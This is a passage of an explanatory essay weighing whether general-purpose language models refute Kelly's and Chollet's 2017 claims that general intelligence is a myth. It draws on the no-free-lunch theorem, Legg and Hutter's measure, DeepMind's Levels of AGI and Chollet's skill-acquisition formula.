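# Do general-purpose language models refute the claim that general intelligence is a myth?

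## What did the sceptics mean when they called general intelligence a myth?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that could perform any intellectual task that a person can. The term implies that people have a general intelligence for the machine to match. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, gives the usual view that people use one intelligence to cook, read, argue and do mathematics, while artificial intelligence is almost always narrow. In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly called superhuman AI a myth and denied that people have general-purpose minds. The same year, the software engineer François Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

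Nine years later, a single AI model can write software, prove theorems, translate between languages and suggest diagnoses. Many people take this as a refutation, but whether it is one depends on which of the sceptics' several claims they mean.

### Specialist and general-purpose systems

A language model is a neural network (a program made of many simple connected units) that developers train to predict the next piece of text. When the network predicts badly, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights. The first and largest stage, pretraining, runs for weeks or months on a very broad body of text and other data, much of it from the internet. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and to reason through problems in steps.

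The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose" for AI that can perform a variety of tasks and is not specialised for one function or domain. This is a fairly low bar, and the report counts even models that predict the structures of biological molecules, because users can adapt them to several related tasks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that generality in this sense describes the range of tasks a model can perform, not how well it performs them, so a general-purpose model may be well behind the best models of its time.

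A specialist system does one task, or a few closely related ones. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not submit a legal chess move even with the board in clear view of its camera. Researchers compare both specialist and general systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. By late 2025, leading language models scored above 90% on a benchmark of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that such scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

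None of this existed when the two essays appeared. The celebrated system of 2017 was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed all human play after three days of playing against itself. Both programs could only play Go, so the idea that machine ability is narrow seemed to simply describe the field.

### Kelly's argument from animals and engineering

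Kelly published his essay in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017, and a copy, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, is on his blog, The Technium. He disputed the forecast that AI will soon become so much smarter than people that it takes their jobs and perhaps drives them extinct. He argued that this forecast rests on five assumptions that lack evidence, and he answered them with five "heresies". Three concern the cost of imitating human thought in another medium, the limits of intelligence, and how much progress thinking alone can produce. The two at issue here are that intelligence is not a single dimension, and that humans do not have general-purpose minds and AIs won't either.

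Kelly's evidence for the first of these comes from animals. He objects to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, which he reads as treating intelligence like loudness, with a small animal near the quiet end, a genius near the loud end, and a future machine beyond the loud end. If that were right, Kelly reasons, someone should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence. Nobody has the evidence to do this. Animals think in very different ways, and each species has both strong and weak abilities. In Kelly's example, a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but is dim in other respects. Machines fit the same pattern, since a calculator exceeds people at arithmetic and a search engine exceeds them at recall.

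Kelly allows in passing that all these animals might share some "general intelligence" that nobody can measure. This is a large concession, because it makes his case depend on the lack of a measure. That lack was a good reason in 2017 to distrust the picture of intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, but a poor reason to call "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, as he does.

To support the second heresy, he imagines a space of all possible minds. The human mind, which evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, is in a corner of this space, and there is no general-purpose spot in the middle. This argument is weak because a mind's position in such a space shows what it resembles but not how many tasks it can do.

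The argument from engineering is stronger. Kelly writes that no designer can make a thing best in every respect, so a mind for all purposes would be like a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs passably and none of them very well. Specialised agents would beat it at each job. He believes that people expect minds to escape this rule only because they wrongly think of their own minds as general, and he sees no evidence that minds do escape it. However, his only support for applying the rule to minds is the general maxim. He also grants that someone could build a general mind, and his list of minds that might one day exist includes a general problem-solver with no self-awareness.

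Kelly therefore forecasts that AIs taken together will exceed people in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better", just as machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person while no one machine beats an average person at everything. He also expects many hundreds of new kinds of machine mind, none of them general purpose. Language models bear most directly on this second forecast. He hedges it near the end, where he writes that he could be wrong, that researchers might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that the chance of a superhuman AI is low but greater than zero.

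### Chollet's argument from situation

Chollet, who created Keras, a programming library for building neural networks, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" later the same year. He argues against one particular story, in which engineers build a "seed AI" slightly better than people at solving problems in general, it designs a better AI, that one designs a better one still, and human intelligence is soon far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had argued for years that such an explosion is a serious danger, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

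Chollet argues that the story fails at the outset because there is no general problem-solving ability for the seed AI to have. His abstract reason is the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no algorithm beats random chance across all possible problems. His concrete reason is that every intelligent system we know is highly specialised: a Go program in playing Go, an octopus in being an octopus, and a human in being human.

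Chollet then argues that intelligence is "situational", meaning that it depends on a body, an environment and a culture. He doubts that a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus on the sea floor would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because a human brain is innately adapted to grasping hands and to eyes on a movable head. He also claims that children who grow up outside human society can no longer acquire language when they return to it. In his view, much of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. If so, improving an agent's brain alone could not raise its intelligence without limit, just as speeding up one conveyor belt cannot raise a factory's output.

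Yudkowsky accepts that people are not absolutely general but denies that much follows from this. Humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not, and humans learn to fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never had to do. He says that any mind needs some experience before it can handle a new body, but that this does not show it needs a lot. He seems right. The octopus case is an untested thought experiment, and whether a skill depends on its surroundings is a separate question from how many skills a mind has. Language models make the difference clearer, because they have a great deal of breadth even though they acquire it by training on the written record of a civilisation, which is close to what Chollet would predict about where intelligence comes from.

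### Why the claim mattered

The classic argument for superintelligence starts by assuming something like general intelligence. Chalmers's *The Singularity* takes a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good as the basic statement of the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine would design better ones. In a summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's critique, the argument is that artificial agents increase their own "general intelligence", which then grows at an accelerating rate. If no such quantity exists, it cannot accelerate, and skill at one activity gives no reason to expect skill at designing AI. If the sceptics were right, then, the argument would fail before anyone had to discuss speeds or dangers. An early reply to Kelly, *Multiple Intelligences,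 and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, objects that all five of his heresies could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because a machine need not be like us or without limit to outperform us.

### Four claims under one name

The *universality claim* is that no problem-solver can be good at all possible problems. Chollet bases it on the no free lunch theorem, and it does not appear in Kelly's essay. No test score could count against it, because even a machine that mastered every task people care about, including translation, programming and medicine, would have mastered only a minute part of all possible problems. Only a fault in the mathematics would overturn it. A critic can accept the claim and still question whether it matters for minds that have to deal with only one world.

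Kelly and Chollet both make the *human-specialisation claim*, that human intelligence is itself specialised, so there is no general intelligence to copy. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) still defend it, writing in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way". The claim joins a premise about people to a conclusion about machines, and different evidence bears on each. Evidence against the premise would be people who become good, without enormous effort, at things unlike anything in their evolutionary past. Yudkowsky's aeroplanes are an example, though a defender can reply that flying still uses human eyes and hands and a cockpit that people designed to suit them. A language model's performance can count only against the conclusion, which a sympathetic reader of Kelly stated explicitly in The New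 Atlantis: since humans have no general-purpose intelligence, it is a mistake to expect one in machines. A machine with a wide range of abilities would show that this conclusion does not follow, even if Kelly and Chollet were right about people.

The *many-dimensions claim* is Kelly's: intelligence is a set of separate abilities, so nobody can rank minds on one scale. Chollet does not rely on it. In a passage reprinted in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018), he treats IQ as a rough predictor of success in life up to a certain level, which already puts people on a scale. It would count against the claim if scores on very different tests rose and fell together, so that one number predicted most of the others, because the abilities would then not be separate in any sense that mattered for ranking. Even if the abilities are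 separate, the conclusion that minds can't be ranked can fail. The Princeton post compares its author with professional baseball players. Playing center field takes running, throwing and hitting, which are distinct skills, but every major-league center fielder is far better than he is at all three, so nobody needs a single scale to say who is the better player. Ranking fails only where each side is better at something, which he thought was true of people and machines then and would remain true for quite a while.

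Kelly's engineering maxim gives the *trade-off claim*, that a system built for one task must beat a system that does everything at that task. Chollet observed that the AI of his day was specialised, but in the passages Yudkowsky quotes he does not claim that it had to be. This is the most testable of the four claims. Read strictly, it is false if a general system matches the best specialist on even one task. Refuting the looser claim that specialists usually win would take such results across many fields. In either case, the result depends on how the systems are compared and classified. A language model that needs a data centre to draw with a chess program running on a telephone has not clearly matched it, and a language model with extra training in radiology could count as either a general system or a specialist.

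Kelly's forecast that no one entity will do everything better than people is safer than any of these, because it stays true as long as machines do at least one human task worse than people. Housework was such a task in late 2025, when the *International AI Safety Report* listed it among the things that general-purpose AI could not do.

The four claims are logically independent, so evidence against one does not carry over to the others. A decathlete who also held the world record in every event would refute the trade-off claim for athletics, but the events would remain as separate as before. Minds might also be ranked on one scale even if, for every task, a machine built for that task did best. Recent authors combine the claims in ways that neither Kelly nor Chollet did. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that intelligence has very many dimensions and that any single number summing them up would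 be arbitrary, but they keep the term "general intelligence" for the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) goes further, arguing that human expertise is brittle and specialised, as the sceptics said, and that a collection of millions of narrow expert modules would therefore deserve to be called general intelligence.

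## Does the no-free-lunch theorem rule out general intelligence?

Chollet's universality claim rests on a theorem whose proof nobody in this debate disputes. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that any two search methods have the same average performance when every possible problem counts equally. A search method tries one point at a time, using all the results so far to pick the next. Picking points at random is one such method, so no method beats random search on average.

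In symbols, let $f$ be a problem, meaning a function that gives every point a score. Let $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ be two methods, $m$ the number of different points each may try, and $\Phi$ a measure of how good the results are. In the notation of Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, the theorem is

$$\sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, \mathcal{A}) = \sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, \mathcal{B})$$

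Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for expected performance, and the sum runs over every possible $f$. The points and scores must be finite in number, which they always are on a digital computer. So if $\mathcal{A}$ does better than $\mathcal{B}$ on some set of problems, $\mathcal{B}$ does better by the same total amount on all the others. This holds even when $\mathcal{B}$ is absurd. Wolpert compares a method that looks for the lowest point by walking downhill with one that walks uphill. Over all possible landscapes, the total margin by which the uphill method wins equals the total margin by which it loses.

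A similar theorem covers learning from examples, where a learner sees some inputs with their correct labels and has to guess the labels of the rest. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that for every situation in which a learner does well, there is an inverse situation in which it does badly.

### An example with eight problems

Suppose there are three inputs, each labeled yes or no. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them, and each way is a possible function. A learner sees the labels of the first two inputs and has to guess the third. If both labels are yes, two functions still fit, yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no, and either guess is right for exactly one of them. The same is true whatever the first two labels are, so any fixed rule for guessing is right for exactly four of the eight functions.

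If the functions are not equally likely, one learner can be more accurate than another. "Always yes" and "always no" are the simplest functions, because the label does not depend on the input. Suppose each of these has a probability of 1/4, and each of the other six has a probability of 1/12. One learner repeats any label it has seen twice and guesses at random when the two labels differ. The first two labels agree with probability 2/3, and the learner is then right three times out of four. When they differ, it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. A contrarian learner, which predicts that a label seen twice will change, is right only 1/3 of the time.

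The first learner only needed simple functions to be more common than others; it did not need to know which function it faced. But if yes-yes-no and no-no-yes each had probability 1/4 instead, the contrarian would be right 2/3 of the time, and no learner could tell from the first two labels which case it was in.

### Why equal weighting does not describe the real world

Chollet's argument needs the equal weighting, and Yudkowsky attacks it in his reply for MIRI. His example is predicting flips of a coin that may be biased. Someone who starts out treating every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely will still say 50-50 after a thousand heads in a row, because a thousand heads followed by a tail is exactly as likely as a thousand heads followed by another head. Laplace's rule of succession starts instead from the assumption that the coin has some fixed bias, and that any bias is as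 likely as any other. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

With 150 heads and 75 tails, this comes to about 2/3.

Yudkowsky then ranks predictors by how general they are. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person can also see that HTTHTTHTT repeats, while Laplace's rule would only learn that heads comes up one time in three. Solomonoff induction, the most general, is an idealised method that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability. No real computer could carry it out. Each predictor copes with a wider range of the environments our universe tends to produce than the one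 before, and Yudkowsky argues that none has to do much worse than chance if the flips have no pattern. He also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and wrote that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI is "not a promising sign".

None of this refutes the theorem. Wolpert writes that he never meant to recommend weighting all problems equally, which is a mathematical tool for comparing methods. The mathematics shows that a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is used on. Observing that real problems have *some* structure isn't enough, because the contrarian's world has structure too. The methods tie again when averaged over all possible ways of weighting problems.

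Wolpert shows how far this problem extends by imagining two scientists who choose among the same learning methods. Both test each method on data held back from training, but the first keeps the one that predicts best and the second keeps the one that predicts worst. Without an assumption about the world, no one can prove that the first scientist will do better on new cases. Wolpert adds that he can hardly imagine a scientist who would side with the second. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) notes that anyone who replaces the equal weighting must justify the change, but that one can also ask why any weighting should be assumed at all.

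This is the problem of induction, which Wolpert traces to David Hume. No one can show, without circular reasoning, that the future will resemble the past. The problem limits what anyone can prove in advance about any inference from experience, so it gives Chollet's position no special support. His more concrete argument, that every known intelligent system is specialised, is also an inference from past cases. If all possible worlds counted equally, those cases would be no evidence about the next system someone builds.

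### Evidence that real problems share a structure

Whether real problems have enough in common for one learner to handle many of them is partly an empirical question, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) set out to test it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, since a very short program can print them. The shortest program for a random string of zeros and ones is usually about as long as the string. Nearly all strings are this hard to compress, since the chance that a program could shorten a random one by 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000. Such data contain nothing to learn, and Goldblum and colleagues prove that when labels are random, almost certainly no model of limited size can do noticeably better than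 guessing once the dataset is large enough.

Real datasets are very different. Goldblum and colleagues found that trained networks could compress the labels of standard image collections, and of most of the data tables they tried, far below the size that random labels would need. In a more surprising experiment, they took tables from unrelated fields, including tables for predicting clicks and airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small network of a type designed for photographs. The network still predicted well on new cases, even though these "images" had no spatial structure it could use. A mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of what the network had learned accounted for most of its performance.

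They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, but untrained copies of an earlier model, GPT-2, with random weights also produced simple, repetitive sequences much more often than chance would. Most of the GPT-2 evidence comes from sequences of only ten symbols, so it shows little more than a built-in bias towards repetition.

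These results make it plausible that one learner can be useful on a wide range of real problems, but they do not show that it will be the best learner for any of them. Goldblum and colleagues also note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input and fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure. A particular network can therefore be unable to capture even a simple pattern.

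### A measure that gives simple environments more weight

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter build a preference for simplicity into the definition of intelligence. Informally, they define it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, and $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game, that sends the agent observations and rewards. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. $E$ contains every environment with that cap whose behaviour a computer program could describe. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The environments could not all have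 equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them.

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, gets a very low score on this measure. It plays chess superbly, but the measure gives little weight to an environment that complex, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected result. No computer can run AIXI or calculate $K$ exactly, so nobody can work out a language model's true score.

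Even a very intelligent agent is not the best in every environment, as one of Legg and Hutter's examples shows. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, but at the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says it. An intelligent player will have noticed the pattern by then and will say "yes", while a player who missed it might say "no" and survive.

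The weighting is still an assumption. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the definition is not feasible, because no finite system could perform well across all computable environments. But the definition does not seem to require this. The formula measures intelligence by degree, and one agent can score higher than another while failing in most environments. Their complaint that nobody can use the formula as a practical test is fairer, and they quote Legg and Hutter conceding this.

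### General and universal intelligence

The dispute resurfaced in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general but that this is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problems it learns from. But he argued that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

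Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, offer an answer in a 2026 paper. They write that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems", and that they feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Arithmetic supports the first claim. A hundred yes-or-no inputs can be combined in about 10³⁰ ways, and storing an arbitrary function that gives a yes or a no for each combination takes one bit per combination, far more memory than any computer has. But the same calculation applies to an octopus, a person and a data centre, so it doesn't show whether one is more general than another. Almost all of the functions outside the sliver also have no pattern, so it is strange to call the inability to learn them a blind spot.

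Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is also weak. A laptop with enough memory could run any program, but this does not make it intelligent, because running a program is much easier than finding the right one. His distinction doesn't need this support, because Yudkowsky's ranking of predictors and Legg and Hutter's formula both give a clear sense in which one system can be more general than another without being universal.

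### What this means for language models

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that learners, including language models, succeed only when their assumptions fit their problems. But no language model could refute the universality claim, because performance summed over all possible functions stays the same whatever the model scores.

People who expect general or superhuman AI don't need the no-free-lunch theorem to be false. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass people at the things people do, and the seed AI that Chollet argued against has to be good at designing AI. Neither has to predict patternless sequences. Chollet's conclusion follows only if "general" means "good at all possible problems", and nobody was claiming that people or machines are general in that sense.

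The theorem also supports the trade-off claim less than it seems to. Goldfeder and colleagues cite it in their case for specialised systems, but it does not imply that getting better at one useful skill makes a system worse at another. Gains on some functions must be offset by losses on others, but those losses can all be on functions that nobody will ever meet. Wolpert and Macready even allow that one method might beat another by a wide margin on some problems and never lose to it by a wide margin, provided that it loses narrowly on many more. Whether a model that gets better at translation must get worse at chess therefore depends on how much the two tasks share and how much capacity the model has, and only experiments can settle that.

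## Is generality a range of skills or an ability to learn new ones?

If generality comes in degrees, there must be something to measure, and researchers have long disagreed about what. In 1968 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. On this view, a general system has many skills. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo paraphrased another pioneer, John McCarthy, as wanting machines to do tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for, which would make generality the ability to learn new skills. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, finds both ideas in Legg and Hutter's phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments.

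A wide range of skills doesn't guarantee an ability to learn new ones. Someone who grew up speaking five languages may be slow to learn a sixth. The same could be true of a language model with a very wide range of skills, so whether it counts as general depends on the definition.

### Levels of AGI

The best-known scheme based on breadth is "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Position* (2023). It rates how well a system performs separately from how many tasks it covers. Performance is compared with that of adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent people. A system at Level 1, "Emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Level 2, "Competent", requires performance at least as good as the median skilled adult's, and Level 3, "Expert", requires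 the 90th percentile. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary of the scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Level 4 requires the 99th percentile and Level 5 requires outperforming everyone.

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems as either narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system's performance level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, the researchers judged ChatGPT and its rivals to be "competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics. They therefore rated these systems "Emerging AGI" and wrote that no public system had reached "Competent AGI".

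Even this low rating counts against Kelly's forecast that none of the new machine minds would be general purpose. But it is consistent with his engineering argument, because a system that does many things passably and few of them very well fits his comparison to a Swiss Army knife. Only ratings at the higher levels would count against that argument.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five levels instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A rating based on "most tasks" also depends on who writes the list. If the list splits mathematics into fifty tasks and conversation into two, a system that is good at mathematics will look very general. Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks.

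A later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single rating with a profile of ten cognitive faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes comparing systems on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Learning is one of the ten, so the breadth approach does take it into account. But the paper also reports that existing benchmarks have large gaps in their coverage of learning, attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. Anyone who calls a model general by this standard is therefore relying on weak evidence about its ability to learn.

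### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment that general intelligence already exists in machines (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Erika Johnson, who described the comment for their university, explains that they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They do not require perfection or mastery of every task, since no person has either. They also do not require human-like workings or superhuman ability.

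Their evidence comes in three tiers of increasing difficulty:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Another group at the university found in March 2025 that judges in such a test took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
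- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the best models meet the first two, and that this is more than anyone requires of another person before calling them generally intelligent.

The argument only works if people have general intelligence, which the comment assumes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some people think general intelligence does not exist even in humans. They call this view "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes this passage in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of the comment on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

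They set aside the view that Kelly and Chollet defended in 2017. Johnson quotes Chen's summary that, insofar as individual people have general intelligence, current models do too. A sceptic can accept this and say that neither people nor models have it. The comment therefore doesn't challenge the premise of the human-specialisation claim, but if it is right about the models, it undercuts the claim's conclusion about machines.

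### Replies to the comment

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to the comment briefly in Nature and at greater length on Marcus's blog. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that the comment confuses success on well-known tests with flexibility in unfamiliar situations. In their view, AGI always meant flexibility, and a 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues still treats dependable performance beyond the usual tests as essential. They point out that developers can train a model on a test, or on material that closely resembles it. They also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed, people frequently withheld judgment while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

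The point about training on tests is good because it gives a reason to expect that high scores will not carry over to new problems. Their broader complaint, that behaviour shows little about the processes behind it, is harder to reconcile with their appeal to Legg and Hutter, whose formula counts only the rewards an agent earns.

In *AI and the human mind*, also published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as two comparable black boxes. He writes that engineers know language models work by statistically predicting text, and that this explains their behaviour without supposing that they are intelligent. He would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does. This standard seems too strong, because people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. We also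 cannot tell which problems a model can solve just from knowing that it predicts text.

On Daily Nous, Daniel Story notices a tension in how the comment uses its own definition. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that people can do. Critics say that some of those tasks involve moving a body, but Chen and colleagues call this requirement an anthropocentric bias, because people would call a disembodied alien intelligent. Story replies that the alien might be intelligent and still lack AGI as they define it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

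Critics also object that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. In a passage that Elisa Freschi quotes and rejects on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is just as good a player as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but there is good reason to expect the faster learner to do better at an unfamiliar game. Chen and colleagues use "intelligence" for the skill the two players share, while Chollet uses it for the ability to learn new skills efficiently.

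### How training data can buy skill

Chollet argues that because nobody is born knowing how to play chess, a person who plays well must have learned, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A machine's skill does not support this inference, because its designers may have built in their own knowledge of the game or given it so much practice that it rarely meets anything new.

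His example of gaining skill through data is a program with a table of past situations, each stored with the right action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one and copies its action. If developers can generate unlimited data, as they can for any video game, they can fill the table until the program plays at any level they like. But it never gets better at handling situations unlike those in the table. A real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It needed 45,000 years of game time, according to the blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, while human professionals need less than ten.

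The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar objection to the Nature comment. He writes that a large enough table of answers could pass any test taken at a keyboard, but no one would call the table intelligent. In 2019 Chollet believed that neural networks worked much like his own table. He accepted that later networks might generalise better, but said that high scores alone could never show that they did.

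### Chollet's formula

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how little built-in knowledge and experience a system needs to become good at new tasks. With some indices left out, his formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

The *scope* is the set of tasks $T$ that the formula averages over. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching that level. $C$ is a curriculum, one possible course of training, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that sometimes fails to learn gets a lower score.

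The fraction contains the main idea, and its three terms all use Kolmogorov complexity. Let $S$ be the shortest program that solves the task, and let $K(S \mid X)$ be the number of bits needed to produce $S$ given $X$.

*Generalisation difficulty* is $GD = K(S \mid R, A_0)/K(S)$, where $R$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training and $A_0$ is the system before training. It is the share of the solution $S$ that neither of them supplies. (Chollet's wording describes it as the share they explain, but his formula gives the opposite.) Suppose a learner has to label points on a line, and sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". This rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. The task is difficult in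 Chollet's sense because the shortest program that fits the training data is not enough to solve the test.

*Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contains before training, $P = [K(S) - K(S \mid A_0)]/K(S)$. Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to $P$.

*Experience* is

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)} \sum_t \left[ K(S \mid A_t) - K(S \mid A_t, d_t) \right]$$

where $A_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives then. Each step counts only for information that is relevant and still new to the system. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from ten lessons, further repetition costs it nothing, but a slow learner that needs a hundred lessons is charged for all of them.

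### Two systems with the same score

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems each start with 200 of those bits, so $P = 0.2$. A lesson contains another 300. The remaining 500 bits are in neither the lesson nor the systems, so $GD = 0.5$. Both systems reach the required skill, which is 90% on the test. For simplicity, let $\omega_T\theta_T = 1$.

The first system learns the lesson on the first pass. Its experience is 0.3, so its intelligence on this task is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second has to go through the lesson six times before it learns anything from it. Its experience is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, so its intelligence is 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25. Both systems would get the same score on a benchmark, but by Chollet's formula the first is four times as intelligent. A third system, whose developers wrote the whole solution into it, would also pass the test, but its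 intelligence is zero because its generalisation difficulty is zero.

As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, which *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* criticises. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests, not as the one true definition. He admits that measuring priors in full would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. ARC, the benchmark he introduced in the same paper, follows this advice by using puzzles on coloured grids that are meant to need only knowledge people are born with.

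### What the scope does to the sceptics' claim

The formula gives no result until someone chooses a scope of tasks, and Chollet chooses the tasks that matter to people. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved to run on the savanna and can also climb Everest or swim the English Channel, but no amount of fitness would help anyone on Venus. He finds similar limits in the mind. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

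Chollet still concludes that human intelligence is highly specialised, which was a premise of his 2017 essay, but he gives up most of the conclusion about machines that he drew from it there. He now treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, uses "general AI" for a system about as general as a person, and accepts that engineers might build such a system or a more general one.

### Is pretraining inheritance or experience?

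Applying the formula to a language model requires deciding how to count pretraining. If the system under test is the untrained network together with its training algorithm, pretraining counts as an enormous amount of experience. If the system is the finished model, everything it retained from pretraining is a prior.

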